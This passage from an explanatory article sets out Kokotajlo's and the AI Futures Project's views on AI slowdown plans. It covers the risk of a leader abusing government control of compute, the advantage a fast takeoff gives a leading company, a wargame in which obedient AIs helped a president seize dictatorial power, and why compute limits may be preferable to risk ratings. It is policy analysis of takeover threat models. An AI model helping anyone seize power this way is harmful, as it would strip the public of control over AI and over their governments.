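A slowdown could also add a political danger. Plan A lets governments decide which algorithms are safe and what companies may use their compute for, and an interviewer asked Kokotajlo whether a president who wanted to be a dictator could abuse that power. Kokotajlo replied that racing is the greater danger. In a fast takeoff, a company with a six-month lead could reach superintelligence while its competitors were still far behind, and whoever controlled the superintelligence would face no comparable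 AI. The same lead matters much less in a slow takeoff, and published research lets competitors catch up.

Kokotajlo's argument depends heavily on transparency, which he thinks is probably the least likely part of the plan to happen. Solving alignment doesn't remove the danger. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, the AIs did what people intended, but the American president used them to become a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

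Some slowdown rules give governments more power than others. The AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could use risk ratings to punish a company it disliked, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. A compute limit applies equally to every frontier company, and a secret exemption would be easier to detect. This is a reason to prefer compute shares even if a well-run risk ceiling would make better use of the same delay.
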